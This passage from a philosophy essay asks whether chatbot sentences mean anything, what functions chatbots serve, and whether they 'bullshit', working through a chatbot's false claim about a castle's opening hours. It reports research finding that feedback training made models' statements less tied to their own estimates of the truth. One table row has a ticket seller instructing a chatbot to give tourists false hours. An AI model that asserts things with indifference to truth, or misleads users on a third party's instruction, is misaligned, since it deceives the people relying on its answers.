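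- *The user.* A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the model's answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- *The readers.* If a frog croaked something that sounded like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

They conclude that the problem is some evidence that models have intentions of their own, at least as interpretationists understand intentions. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the simpler option of denying that the invented names refer to anyone, while still holding that the rest of a model's text has derivative meaning.

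Millikan's idea that people copy relations suggests another solution. People have long introduced new names by describing someone and then using the name for whoever fits the description. A model could copy that pattern, just as it copies the pattern of an indicative sentence, and "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre although the name is new. Those who think that naming requires an intention will reply that the model has copied the pattern without the intention. This disagreement doesn't affect the tourist's case, because her castle already had a name.

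### Meaning without intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye would say that the tourist's case has the same problem. Their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) begins with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false, because she meant the animal.

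They then generalise from this example. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect it to the conventions of one of them. In their view, that takes a speaker with suitable beliefs and intentions, which can be implicit, since few people could state the conventions they follow. They argue that language models don't have even implicit ones. A chatbot's output therefore has only *ersatz meaning*, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. On this view, the tourist now has a false belief about the castle, but the chatbot's sentence can't have failed, because it was never true or false.

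As part of their case, Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model stores "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it refers to the animal or to the sports equipment. This is true only of the numbers a network starts with, before its layers revise them. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly, the activations for "bat" in the model's answer can differ from those for "bat" in a sentence about cricket. That difference may not amount to an intention, but it could do some of what Hattangadi and Schoubye think only an intention can do.

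Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were also the same, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and print the same sentences. Lederman and Mahowald claim that a model is sensitive to intelligibility, but Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that it is sensitive only to statistics that go with intelligibility. However, a photocopier would also print the same page whether the original was in English or English*, and Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original. On a historical account, identical sentences can differ in meaning because of where they came from, just as identical networks can differ in their functions.

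A chatbot's output differs from a photocopy in that somebody meant every sentence on the original page, whereas perhaps nobody has ever meant the sentence the chatbot printed. Anyone who thinks a speaker must settle what each new sentence means will side with Hattangadi and Schoubye. For Millikan, the words and the grammatical form already have functions, and together these are enough to settle what the sentence means.

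### What the product is for

A chatbot can also have functions that depend on its makers and users. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp 2023) uses such functions to explain what makes an AI system trustworthy. Simion and Kelp hold that being trustworthy means being strongly disposed to meet one's obligations. Machines may lack goodwill, but they can have obligations in the undemanding sense in which a heart ought to pump blood.

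Some of these obligations come from a *design function*, which is what the makers intended the machine to do. Others come from the selected-effect functions of machines of that type. Suppose a company designs a cancer-detection program that ignores the most common tumours. The program works as its makers intended, but it isn't trustworthy, because programs of that type exist to find tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the selected-effect function overrides the design function when the two conflict. So if a company stated in its small print that its chatbot was only for entertainment, the tourist could reply that people use chatbots because they answer questions.

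Simion and Kelp also apply their theory to the practice of telling people things. They think the practice has lasted because it gives hearers knowledge, so it malfunctions when the teller doesn't know. This is a stricter standard than producing true beliefs. Suppose the chatbot had guessed correctly that the castle was open on Mondays. The sentence would have served its function on Millikan's account, but Simion and Kelp would still count this as a malfunction, because a lucky guess doesn't give the tourist knowledge.

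In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) agrees that Simion and Kelp's theory works for cancer detection, where training aims at accuracy. But few AI systems have purely representational functions of this kind. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, which it can do by recommending conspiracy theories. If every function creates obligations that matter to trustworthiness, the system could be perfectly trustworthy while doing this. If only representational functions do, the theory can't distinguish it from AlphaCode, a program that writes useful code. Carter says ChatGPT also lacks a representational function, because its makers optimised it for fluent conversation, even if that made it less accurate.

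In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that their theory is primarily about how trustworthy an AI system is at performing a particular function. YouTube's system may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching, but it isn't trustworthy at preventing the spread of conspiracy theories, because that isn't one of its functions. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out murders.

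Rune Nyrup raised the same objection as Carter and proposed a different source of obligations. On Nyrup's view, an AI system that takes on a human-like role in a social practice is subject to the norms that should govern that role. A chatbot that answers tourists' questions would then have some of the obligations of a clerk at an information desk, whatever its makers wanted. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines have also taken over human roles, and that holding them to moral norms is implausible. They place the moral obligations on people, who should decide whether and how to use the machine. But Nyrup's proposal can explain the tourist's complaint even if the chatbot isn't a moral agent, provided that the practice of answering questions has a standard of accuracy that applies to the chatbot's answers.

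On Simion and Kelp's account, what the tourist can expect from the chatbot depends on its functions. If its only function is fluent conversation, as Carter claims of ChatGPT, its reply about the castle succeeded. It is less plausible that fluent conversation is the only function of a product whose makers have trained it to give accurate answers, and whose customers would leave if it didn't. Such a product can have the functions of conversing fluently and answering accurately, and a fluent falsehood fulfils only the first.

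### Whether chatbots produce bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that saying chatbots "hallucinate" is misleading. The word suggests that a chatbot normally perceives the world and occasionally slips, although the same process produces its true and false sentences. They prefer Frankfurt's term "bullshit". A bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, does not have to pay attention to it.

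They distinguish *soft bullshit*, which is speech produced with indifference to the truth, from *hard bullshit*, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, since its makers designed it to write text that resembles human speech. It may produce hard bullshit too, if a system designed to seem concerned with the truth counts as intending to mislead. On this view, the sentence about the castle would have been bullshit even if the castle had been open.

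Nobody calls a thermometer's readings bullshit, even though it doesn't care about the truth, because they depend on the temperature. A chatbot should therefore count as indifferent to the truth only to the extent that what it prints doesn't depend on what is true, or at least on its own information about what is true. Liang and colleagues' "bullshit" index can't exceed 1, so if it nearly doubled after training on human feedback, it can't have started much above a half. Before that training, then, what the models told users was related to their internal estimates of the truth. Post-training can also make a model's answers depend more closely on the truth, for example when a program checks them. The charge of bullshit therefore fits some models, and some subjects, better than others.

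Hicks, Humphries and Slater's charge also concerns how a sentence is produced, which doesn't settle what the sentence is for. A tour guide who makes up stories about a castle and presents them as history is bullshitting, and may not care whether any of them are true. But the tourists take his stories for history and can complain if they turn out to be false. He relies on a form of speech that people believe because it is often used to tell the truth. A chatbot's answers could likewise have the function of being true even if the chatbot had no beliefs and was entirely indifferent to the truth.

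### One false sentence, five causes

The tourist's complaint might be about the sentence, the chatbot as a product, or the network inside it. Which of them is at fault depends partly on why the chatbot printed "The castle is open on Mondays". The table applies Millikan's account to the sentence, Simion and Kelp's to the product, and a selected-effect account to the network, on the assumption that people use this chatbot because it answers questions correctly.

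| Why the chatbot printed the sentence | Did the sentence fail? | Did the product fail? | Did the network malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The castle changed its hours after training | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model had no information and guessed | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A hardware fault altered some of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ticket seller instructed it to say so | Yes | Yes, though not by design | No |
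| The user had asked for a ghost story | No | No | No |

Hattangadi and Schoubye would put "no" in every row of the first column, because they think the sentence has no meaning. They could still accept the rest of the table, since a product that leaves its users with false beliefs has failed them whether or not its output means anything.

When the castle changes its hours, the network still does what training shaped it to do. Kelp and Simion argue similarly that a satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car guides no one but violates no obligation, because it ought to guide people only in normal conditions. Likewise, a state that stored the castle's old hours might have the function of being true and fail to fulfil it, even though no part of the network is defective.

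The guess is harder to classify. If training rewarded confident guesses, whatever produced this one was working as it should. But suppose developers also trained the model to indicate how confident it was, and that training formed a mechanism for withholding claims the model had no information about. If that mechanism failed to withhold the guess, it malfunctioned. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which had happened, because the sentence would be the same in either case.

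The ticket seller's chatbot resembles the hotel owner. Its network may contain an accurate representation of the castle's hours that it would use if the tourist asked it to plan her week around the days the castle was shut. The chatbot printed a false sentence because it was following an instruction, so the falsehood isn't evidence that its network represents the hours wrongly.
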